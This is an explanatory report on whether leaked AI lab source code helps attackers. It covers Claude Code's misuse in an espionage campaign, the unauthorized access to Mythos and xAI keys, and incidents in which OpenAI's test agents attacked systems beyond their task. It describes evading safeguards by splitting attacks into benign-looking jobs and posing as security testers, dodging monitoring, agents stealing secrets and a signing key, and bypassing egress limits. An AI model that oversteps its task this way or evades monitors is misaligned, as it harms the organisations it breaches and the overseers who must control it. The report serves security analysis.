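*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) dates Claude Code's first release to February 2025 and lists subscriptions from $20 a month. A subscriber gets both the harness and Claude, while someone with the leaked files has to find a model, which may be weaker. The harness may also work less well with another model, since Anthropic and OpenAI optimised their tools for their own models, according to METR.

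Competitors do copy Claude Code, but not necessarily from the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of rivals' code and found that, between April and July 2026, Codex CLI adopted Claude Code's exact names for its hooks, which let users insert their own checks. Codex CLI also added a function to import Claude Code sessions, and OpenHands, an open-source harness, added the ability to read Claude Code plugins. Users work with hooks and plugins directly, so a rival could copy these features without seeing the source code.

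A skilled group could still save some development time by copying Claude Code's method for shortening conversations from the leaked files. It could also run a modified copy of Claude Code with an open-weight model, out of sight of any AI company, but that secrecy comes from the open-weight model, so the group could get it with an open-source harness too.

### Attacks before and after the leak

People misused Claude Code long before the leak. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used it to break into organisations, steal their data and extort them. The criminal wrote his preferred methods into a CLAUDE.md file, where users normally put their instructions for the tool.

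A larger case followed within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

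The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. The framework kept track of the attack and combined results across sessions, so Claude could continue the attack for several days.

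Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours inside a victim's database, extracting accounts and sorting them by value, before a human approved which data to take.

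The attackers had a working set-up six months before the source code leaked. They mostly used open-source hacking tools, connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a public standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic writes that the attackers' own development work went into integration, not new capabilities. The leaked files might have shortened that work, but they wouldn't have solved the group's two main problems. The first was that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Automatic tests could catch some of these false results, but the attackers could have added such tests without Anthropic's code. The second was that every request went to Anthropic's servers, so the company could spot the pattern and ban the accounts.

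Anthropic is the only source for this account, which it also uses to argue that defenders need AI. But it has little reason to invent an attack that its own safeguards at first failed to prevent, even to promote its products.

The campaign was not an isolated case. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a period that ended as the leak happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits. Both involved misuse of Claude itself.

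No known public report describes an attack that used the leaked code as tooling, with either Claude or an open-weight model. The best-documented harm is still the malware that criminals passed off as the leaked code. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that Zscaler, a security company, found the malware Vidar and GhostSocks in a GitHub repository that offered a "leaked" Claude Code with no message limits, which confirmed the pete-builds account. But Trend Micro, another security company, had seen criminals using AI-themed bait since at least February 2026, so they were adapting an existing scam to the leak.

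The lack of documented attacks is only modest evidence that none took place. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use a copy of its harness with an open-weight model on their own hardware. A victim might find evidence of stolen data and malicious commands but no sign of which harness sent the commands. Even if an attacker did use the leaked code, it would be hard to show that they couldn't have done the same with Codex CLI.

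Leaked tooling could be more useful to someone who also had the weights of an unreleased model. OpenAI says it trains its models with the same kind of context handling it uses in its products, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how badly a model can perform without it. A thief would learn from the lab's own harness how the lab meant the model to work, including any unreleased tools. The thief could probably get most of the same benefit from an open-source harness and some experiments, but the leaked code would save time.

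## Does seeing the safety systems make them easier to defeat?

A code leak could also help people misuse a model by showing them how a lab tries to stop misuse. Some safeguards work just as well against someone who has read the code, but others lose much of their value once an attacker knows the rules.

### When secrecy protects a system

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to know the design, and replacing it can take years, while changing a key can take minutes. Cryptographers widely accept this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, and dismiss relying on a hidden design as "security through obscurity".

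Soldiers see it differently, since no army would publish a map of its minefields. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) tried to reconcile the two views with the example of a pit covered with leaves. An intruder who doesn't know about the pit may fall in, but the trick rarely works for long, because intruders learn where the pit is and tell others. Secrecy therefore protects best when attackers get only one try, learn nothing from it or can't pass on what they learned. Most software meets none of these conditions, because hackers can easily attack the same program many times, learn from each attempt and post what they find online.

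Swire argued that a hidden camera is different because an intruder can walk past it many times without noticing it. Surveillance therefore still benefits from secrecy when other defences do not. In a later comment on Adam Shostack's blog, he called surveillance "the one clear area" where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

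| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

The safeguards around an AI model do not all belong in the same box.

### What the code would reveal about each safeguard

Code reveals less about trained refusals than about other safeguards. A model's tendency to refuse comes from its weights, so the code could show how the lab trained the model but not how the trained model behaves. Training scripts and tests might list the topics that worried the lab and the kinds of request the model should refuse. An attacker can learn much of this by asking the model, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. Users of a public product can also test its refusals repeatedly, so a lab cannot count on secrecy to keep those refusals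 effective.

A filter checks what a user sends or what the model answers, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. Some filters are lists of rules, which anyone with the code could read in full. Others are classifiers, models trained to score how dangerous a message looks. The code around a classifier would show which messages it checks, the threshold score for blocking one, and what happens next. It would not normally include the classifier's weights, and without them an attacker who knows the threshold still can't tell what score a message will get.

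A thief who also had the trained classifier would gain much more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) discusses Grover, a University of Washington model that could both write and detect fake news articles. When the researchers removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them first. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Machine learning researchers have repeatedly found that defences which hold against standard attacks do worse against attackers who know how those defences work.

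Monitoring is the safety system that depends most on secrecy. It looks for patterns across many requests or accounts, which is how Anthropic spotted the 2025 espionage campaign. It works like Swire's hidden camera, because users see the model's answers but not the lab's records. Banned users know that something gave them away, but not what it was. Leaked monitoring code could show which patterns the lab looks for, over what period, and when it asks a person to review a case.

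A lab can limit the damage by changing its monitoring rules. Swire similarly recommended moving the pits between attacks so that intruders' knowledge went out of date. But the lab has to know about the leak. It will soon hear about an accidental publication, but someone who quietly copied the rules could keep using them until the lab happened to replace them. Swire adds that openness about surveillance may still be worthwhile for reasons other than security, such as checking that it is legal.

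Account checks rely only partly on secrecy. They can include identity documents, payment details and limits on which countries a lab serves. Customers see these requirements when they sign up, and a well-run identity check works even if everyone knows about it. A lab may also look for hidden signs of fraud in new accounts, which are more useful if fraudsters don't know them. But people already get past account checks by buying illicit access or opening fraudulent accounts, and nobody has reported that they needed leaked code to do it.

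Code reveals most about permission systems, which decide what an agent may do on a computer. They are mostly ordinary software, and the Claude Code files included the rules and command checks. A well-made permission system does not need secrecy, because a rule that stops an agent from deleting files works equally well if everyone has read it. The danger is that readable source code makes mistakes easier to find, such as a situation the programmers overlooked. An outsider could then trick the agent into an action that the checks should have stopped, and the likely victim is the person using the agent.

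These safeguards also overlap. Someone who wants dangerous help from a public product has to get past the account checks, the filters, the model's own refusals and the monitoring, so knowing how one works doesn't remove the others. An intruder who reached an internal model that ran without safeguards would face none of these layers.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

If source code makes mistakes easier for attackers to find, it also makes them easier for defenders to find and fix. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, showed that the two effects cancel out under ideal conditions. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so each further flaw takes longer. In a large program with many flaws, the chance that the next test will expose one is roughly:

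chance of failure = K ÷ t

Here t is the time testers have already spent, and K depends on the quality of the code at the start. Suppose hiding the source makes each flaw take λ times as long to find. This slows attackers, but it slows testers who lack the source just as much, so they will have removed fewer flaws by the time the attackers start. The two factors of λ cancel, and the chance is still K ÷ t.

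The result in Anderson's (2005) *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* applies only to an ideal world, and he listed many ways in which the real one differs. He recalled that some readers took the result to mean that open systems are never more secure than closed ones.

A leak is one such departure, because attackers get the source after much of the testing is over. If outsiders have tested a program for 10,000 hours without its source, and having the source makes flaws ten times easier to find, their testing has removed only as many flaws as 1,000 hours with the source would have. By Anderson's formula, an attacker who got the source would then find flaws ten times as fast as before. Defenders would need another 9,000 hours of testing with the source to bring the rate back down.

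These numbers are illustrative, and they exaggerate the jump for a lab whose own engineers have always had the source. AI agents could also do the extra testing quickly, though attackers can use them too. The jump would be largest for code that outsiders have never been able to test. Anderson notes that most flaws are in recently added code and that the source makes such code easier to identify. The Claude Code files, for example, include unreleased features.

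Attackers can also have a lasting advantage. In Anderson's extreme example, a system has a million flaws that each take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw, and finding any one of them takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only about one in a thousand.

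Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it either. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing the flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lessons of software security carry over to AI. They were writing about published research, after a debate over OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back the full GPT-2 model. They argue that disclosure helps defenders only if a good fix exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Software often meets both conditions, since programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive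 on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

The safeguard weaknesses that are hardest to fix are mostly in the weights, which a code leak usually leaves out. A mistake in a permission check is an ordinary software flaw, which engineers can correct and send out as an update. But if a classifier or a model has learned the wrong thing, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the lab may have to retrain it and check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else.

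How much someone gains from the code also depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe expect disclosure to help most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A lone amateur might not know what to do with a lab's monitoring code, while a capable state could work out some of the rules through its own experiments. A skilled criminal group is probably closer to the zone than either. AI agents that explain the code could bring amateurs into the zone.

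### Stolen code at Microsoft and F5

In March 2022 a criminal group called LAPSUS$ stole source code from Microsoft and published 37 gigabytes of files. According to CPO Magazine, the files covered web infrastructure, websites and mobile apps, but not Windows or Office. Microsoft (2022) said that the group had compromised a single account with limited access, and that no customer code or data was involved. It also said that it "does not rely on the secrecy of code as a security measure" and that seeing the code did not increase the risk.

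US authorities responded very differently in October 2025 to a theft from F5, whose BIG-IP products manage and protect network traffic for companies and government agencies. The intruders had long-term access to F5's development systems. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that they took part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws F5 was still working on.

On the day F5 disclosed the theft, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive. In *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), FedRAMP, the government programme that authorises cloud services, quotes CISA's warning that the stolen code could help the intruders find unknown flaws and develop attacks to exploit them. CISA also called the group an "imminent threat" to federal networks. FedRAMP gave providers one week to patch or otherwise protect their F5 equipment.

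In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, confirmed that the intruders had seen information about high-severity flaws. F5 had since issued patches, and he knew of no attacks that used those flaws.

Microsoft and F5 both lost source code, so that alone does not explain the difference. F5's intruders also had reports of unfixed flaws, which saved them the work of searching the code. Fixes also take longer to reach F5's customers. Microsoft can correct its own websites centrally, but each BIG-IP customer has to install the update on their own systems. Customers downloaded the new versions 24,000 times within a week, but Burger could say only that a significant number were on their way to running them.

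The intruders also had different aims. LAPSUS$ used stolen data for extortion and announced its thefts, prompting Microsoft to step in while the group was still at work. F5's intruders were linked to China and had been in its network for at least 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026).

Microsoft had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Its post describes how LAPSUS$ searched code repositories for passwords and other credentials, so leaked code can increase the risk when it contains them. CISA had more reason to be cautious, because it would have faced blame if it had said nothing and an attack had followed.

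It is still unclear whether the stolen F5 code led to attacks. In March 2026 F5 announced that attackers could use one BIG-IP flaw to run their own code on a system, not just disrupt it as the company had believed, and that some were already doing so. F5 had first published its advisory on the flaw the day it disclosed the theft. Attackers may have found the flaw in the stolen code, but they could also have found it by studying the patch. F5's advisory gave no date for the first attacks. The October patch worked, so customers who installed it quickly may have avoided the attacks.

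An AI lab can change its filters, monitoring and account checks centrally because they run on servers it controls, as Microsoft can with its websites. But Claude Code, like BIG-IP, runs on users' machines, so an old version stays vulnerable until its user updates it.

The closest match to F5's flaw reports would be a lab's records of tests in which someone got past its safeguards. An attacker with those records would not have to search for the weaknesses, and the records could stay useful longer than a software flaw report if the lab had to retrain a model to fix the problem. The Claude Code files included programmers' comments about past weaknesses, which are a milder version of such records. Public accounts of the 2026 leaks do not mention fuller records.

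### Flaws in coding agents

Tech Times reports that other security experts shared Roy Paz's worry that the leaked Claude Code files could help attackers get around its safeguards. The article doesn't name any flaw found in the files or any fix Anthropic made as a result, so it gives little evidence of whether the leak made Claude Code less secure in practice.

Researchers can find serious flaws in a coding agent without a leak. The day before the Claude Code files came out, the security company BeyondTrust reported a critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). The flaw could have exposed the tokens Codex uses to access users' GitHub repositories. An attacker with such a token might then have reached other projects in the same organisation.

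The flaw is an imperfect example of what researchers can find without code, because it affected Codex's command-line version, whose source OpenAI had already published. But it also affected the web version, which runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI fixed the flaw and restricted what the tokens could do and how long they lasted. Those restrictions also limit the damage from future flaws, whether or not the attacker has read the code.

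The Hacktron researchers also broke in without OpenAI's private code, and OpenAI fixed the problem within a day of their report. Having the code might have saved either team time, but these two cases cannot show how much.

A better test would compare how many flaws researchers found in Claude Code in the months before and after the leak, allowing for the extra attention the leak attracted. A rise would not necessarily mean users were less safe. If researchers reported the flaws and Anthropic fixed them before anyone exploited them, the leak could have left Claude Code more secure.

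## Can leaked code lead an intruder to the unreleased model itself?

An intruder who reaches a lab's own copy of an unreleased model does not need to rebuild it. Leaked code can help an intruder reach that copy, because it sometimes contains credentials such as passwords and keys. It also contains many names and addresses of internal services, and it can show which accounts have access to them. Internal documents often contain the same information.

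Some credentials would only let an intruder send requests to the model on the lab's servers, while others might give access to the storage where the lab keeps the weights. The lab cannot take back copied weights, though it can stop someone from using its servers.

### How keys end up in public code

A program that uses a model over the internet sends an API key, a long string of characters, with each request. The server uses the key to identify its owner and which models they may use, so anyone who copies the key can send requests in the owner's name. Someone testing a script may paste a key into the code, or leave it in a settings file in the same folder, and then upload everything to GitHub. Deleting the file afterwards doesn't remove the key from the earlier versions that GitHub keeps, or from copies other people may have made.

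In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz searched GitHub for credentials belonging to companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. They searched official repositories, old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal accounts. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub had leaked credentials that the researchers could verify. Almost half of the researchers' warnings never reached the company or got no reply.

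The percentage is a poor measure of how much damage the keys could have done. Many were for accounts with outside services, and the companies Wiz names, ElevenLabs and LangChain, are not frontier labs. Wiz also sells security software, so it benefits from alarming results. But one case was clearly serious. At an unnamed company, a token in a deleted copy of some code gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Hugging Face stores the model files themselves, so the token may well have let a stranger download the weights.

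The supply of such keys is growing. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that 29 million credentials leaked on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year, and links the use of AI coding assistants to a doubled leak rate. Most of these credentials have nothing to do with AI labs, but an attacker no longer needs much patience to find the few that do. OpenAI has disclosed that its own models searched GitHub for leaked keys during training (Kovacs, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, 2026).

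### The xAI keys

In early 2025 a member of xAI's technical staff published a key on GitHub that worked for at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for credentials, said the models the key could reach included a research model, a model whose name referred to SpaceX, and grok-2.5V, which appeared to be an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok. GitGuardian believed that xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

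GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team on 30 April. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, and the repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Neither xAI nor the employee responded to KrebsOnSecurity.

A similar leak followed in July. Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, uploaded a script containing an xAI key that worked for at least 52 models, according to another article by KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The repository came down soon after a security consultant, Philippe Caturegli, warned Elez, but Caturegli said the key still worked. Removing the code doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the key. It is less clear whether this key gave access to any unreleased model, since the newest one on its list was a version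 of Grok 4, which xAI released that month.

The first xAI leak is the clearest example of public code giving access to an unreleased model. One line of code was enough to provide that access without a break-in. The damage could have been much smaller if xAI had limited the employee's key to the models the script used, or set it to expire after a few days.

KrebsOnSecurity reports no misuse of the key, although an outsider could have used it quietly during those two months. A key for sending requests normally lets its holder use a model but not change it, and nothing in the article shows that this one allowed more. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, therefore probably overstated the risk when she warned that an attacker could "tweak" the model for their own purposes or plant code in xAI's supply chain.

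### How outsiders found Mythos

In April 2026 a small group of people from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on 21 April. The group needed a series of other people's mistakes, which Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes:

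1. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use.
2. Lapsus$, the group behind the 2022 theft from Microsoft, used the compromised tool to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. It allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data.
3. The stolen data revealed how Anthropic had named and stored earlier models.
4. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors already had access to some of the company's services. The forum group used the naming pattern to guess where Mythos was, and the worker's access to get in.

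They did this on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited release to some 40 organisations, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration backed up the account, so the basic claim is probably true. In CBS News's *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had found no breach beyond them. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* (2026) reports that the group also claimed to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models, but the evidence for that is thinner because it comes from the group itself.

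None of this required Anthropic's source code. The worker's access probably mattered more than the guess, because most people who knew the address could not have logged in. But the naming pattern did help, and code is full of names like these. So even if leaked files contain no credentials, as Anthropic said of the Claude Code leak, they may still be useful to someone who has a login from elsewhere.

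In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access to Mythos. He also claimed that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, though a state that wanted access would have had plenty of people to approach.

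### Using a model and holding its weights

The Mythos group and anyone who found the xAI keys could use a model but did not have its weights. Every request went to servers that the lab or its contractor controlled, so the company could see what the intruders asked, block dangerous requests and cut off their access. According to Tom's Hardware, the Mythos group avoided prompts about cybersecurity and asked for simple things such as websites so that Anthropic would not notice.

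A company can cut off an intruder's access only after it finds out about it. The first xAI key worked for about two months, and the Mythos group still had access after two weeks. An intruder can do a lot in that time and keep the results. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A criminal group with the same access could have searched other software for flaws and kept a list to exploit after Anthropic shut it out, though the search might have set off Anthropic's monitoring.

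Stolen access would also let an intruder distill an unreleased model, by training another model on its answers, which would otherwise be impossible. A few thousand answers can be enough for a useful training set, and someone with a working key could collect that many in days. The resulting copy would be partial, but the lab could not recall it.

Someone with the weights can run the model on their own chips, without the lab's filters, account checks or monitoring. They can also remove many of its refusals through further training and pass copies to others.

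A major criminal group that could not afford to rebuild a frontier model could still afford to run a stolen one. Eight chips can run a compressed copy of Mistral Large 4 and cost about $140,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. The newest chips cost more, and a frontier lab's strongest model may be larger, but the bill would probably still fit within RAND's $1 million budget for such a group.

### The 956 secrets

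An unplanned attack by OpenAI's own agents shows what an intruder might find inside a lab. In July 2026, during the tests in which they broke into Hugging Face, the agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that on 19 July they stole tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets.

The secrets were in a secrets management service, a central store that gives each program the keys it needs. Companies use such services to keep keys out of their code. This is safer, but an intruder who gets into the store can find hundreds of keys in one place. Someone reading leaked code might see only the names of the store and the accounts that can open it, but would still learn what to attack next.

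The count of 956 secrets doesn't show how close the agents came to any weights, because most of the secrets might have been for minor services. OpenAI describes only a few. They include the main keys to Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to its research systems, and credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, which an intruder might be able to use to interfere with the monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't report that they reached weights, but it doesn't rule it out.

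An outsider would have had a harder start, because OpenAI had placed the agents on its own research network and given them a computer. But the agents were trying to solve a test and had no reported interest in stealing a model. A thief with the same 956 secrets would have searched them for any that gave access to stored model weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an intruder who can find software flaws can use public credentials to reach private code. Agents found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset. They combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its servers, where they collected keys to its private network, cloud accounts and messaging service. They used those keys to download four private code repositories, which an intruder could search for more credentials. The agents went from running code in one isolated part of the system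 to having administrator-level access in several parts in under 13 hours.

A criminal group could not have copied this exactly, because an unreleased research model did most of the work. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public release also took part.

### Internal copies without safeguards

Labs often run internal models with safeguards off because a test of how well a model can attack computers is useless if a filter blocks the attempt. OpenAI says the agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the cyber safeguards and instructions that come with its public products, as well as the second model that reviews risky actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar account of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while running without cyber safeguards.

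Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thinks the problem goes beyond these tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he said at a briefing in September 2026 that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that labs had not deployed internal safeguards. He named no specific case, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is outside testing.

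Some internal copies are also "helpful-only" models, which are trained to do what the user asks but not to refuse. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that an insider could misuse such a model, and that weak security at AI companies could let outsiders gain access to one too.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack systems outside its task. The rate was more than 100 times lower with the instructions and tooling from its public products than in the bare set-up used for research. The experiments measured only attacks that nobody had asked for, so they don't show how well those instructions and tooling would stop a user who wanted an attack.

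Missing safeguards matter most when an intruder can use the model but doesn't have its weights. A thief with the weights can remove most safeguards anyway, but someone with only an access key has to use the model as the server runs it. A key to a testing system might give access to a model that helps with attacks the public version would refuse to assist. It is not known whether the copies of Mythos and Grok that outsiders could reach had their full safeguards.

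### What still protects the weights

An intruder with a lab's code and some of its keys must still get past several barriers to reach the weights. The lab's own security levels partly determine how strong those barriers must be.

Labs keep weights apart from their code, so an intruder in a repository like OpenAI's monorepo would still need separate access to the weights to get a model. But a lab cannot keep its weights in one place, because it needs copies wherever it trains, tests or runs the model. After the July incident, OpenAI removed copies of the research model from their original locations, moved them to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. It reported that the weights were locked down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another, little-used version from the same family. A lab can therefore overlook a copy of its own model, and an intruder might find one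 that the lab has forgotten to protect.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless without its key. OpenAI (2026) encrypted the research model after the incident and took away researchers' access to it. A model is harder to protect with encryption while people are using it, because the chips have to work with the decrypted weights. An intruder might also find the decryption key in a secrets store.

Narrow permissions limit what each stolen credential can do. At Hugging Face, one GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a server and used them to read information about that server. When it tried to list the wider system and read its secrets, the system denied access. The research model found credentials with broader permissions and got much further.

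Weights are also slow to move. The time it takes to copy a file is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The table applies this to Mistral Large 4, which is 2.1 terabytes. A thief could first compress the model to about 0.53 terabytes, or half a byte per weight, but compression would make the model slightly worse.

| Outgoing speed | Full size | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
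| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 47 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours |

A strict limit on outgoing data could therefore delay a thief until the model is no longer valuable. Without such a limit, a model's size offers little protection. Lapsus$ allegedly took 4 terabytes from Mercor, nearly twice the full size of Mistral Large 4.

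Limits on outgoing data work only if they cover every path. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they reached the internet through Artifactory and downloaded a 731-megabyte file. They also created new entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says it is now restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations, blocking workloads from changing their own network limits, and watching for unusually large transfers.

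A lab can revoke a leaked key within minutes if it knows about the leak. But the agents at OpenAI also stole a signing key, which lets its holder create new credentials that the system accepts as genuine. Days later, agents in another test found a copy of the key material in a cache that anyone on the system could read, and used it to make themselves an administrator credential. Revoking the old credentials would not have kept them out, so OpenAI also had to replace the signing key to stop other intruders from doing the same.

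Monitoring can help a lab stop a theft in progress, but only if someone acts on the alerts. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test. On 19 July an alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, and staff began shutting down the tests at 17:37. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could have copied all of Mistral Large 4 between the alert and the shutdown.

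OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and says the expanded system would have caught the early activity more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the system can read the reasoning only of models that OpenAI runs, so it can't monitor a human intruder or an agent running on someone else's chips. OpenAI has to rely on other measures against them, such as the sensors it is adding to individual machines and decoys that set off an alarm when someone accesses them.

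Insiders with authorized access are the hardest to spot. An employee whose job includes moving model weights between clusters would not need to steal a key or guess an address, and a large internal transfer under their name might look like ordinary work. Leaked code would not help such an employee much, but it could help an outsider work out which employee's account to steal.

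## What do the law and the labs' security rules protect?

US trade secret law protects a lab's code and methods because they are worth money. Anyone who steals the code, or knowingly buys stolen code, can face prosecution or a lawsuit. Courts act only after a theft, so labs also rely on their own security rules, which some governments now require large developers to publish. These rules are meant to prevent dangerous misuse, but they deal mostly with model weights. Neither the law nor the rules are well suited to cases where leaked code makes a model easier to misuse.

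### What counts as a trade secret

To be a trade secret, information must be secret, it must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. The owner doesn't have to register it, whereas an inventor who wants a patent has to publish the invention. Training code, data recipes, unpublished methods and model weights can all qualify as trade secrets.

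The second condition, which lawyers call "reasonable measures", is less demanding than it may sound, and a company can meet it and still be easy to steal from. Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* describes the standard as basic, good-faith measures. *Lessons Learned From Prosecution of Google Employee for Theft of Trade Secrets*, advice to employers from the law firm Maynard Nexsen, suggests encryption, limits on access, security audits and confidentiality agreements. Google's contracts required employees to keep confidential information strictly secret, use it only for Google's benefit and keep no copies when they left.

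Trade secret law forbids people to take a secret by improper means, such as a break-in or a breach of confidence, but it lets them discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. A rival that took apart the compact version of Claude Code might have broken Anthropic's terms of use, but that alone would not have been theft of a trade secret.

Publication ends trade secret protection, even when the owner publishes by mistake, because information that anyone can read is no longer secret. But it does not clear someone who took the information earlier. At a hearing in the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, the judge said of the copying Ding had finished by April 2023, "The crime is completed" (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). The judge was addressing a different legal point,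 but by the same reasoning, Ding would still have stolen secrets if someone else had published Google's files a year later.

US law also covers people who learn a secret through someone else's mistake if they know, or should know, about the mistake. So a competitor who read that Anthropic had published the Claude Code files by accident and downloaded them in the first hour took a greater legal risk than one who read about the same features in the press a month later. Anthropic lost the secrecy of that version of Claude Code, but not of its training code, its model weights or anything it wrote afterwards.

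If Mistral's code is sold quietly to a few buyers rather than published, the company can argue that the code is still secret and sue anyone who knowingly uses it, provided it can identify them.

### What prosecution did in the Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets. Courthouse News gives a higher total, 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, because it counts everything he transferred.

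The trade secrets described how Google builds the supercomputers that train its models. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, a network card for fast communication, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Someone with another lab's training code would lack this kind of knowledge, since that code is written to run on a cluster that already works.

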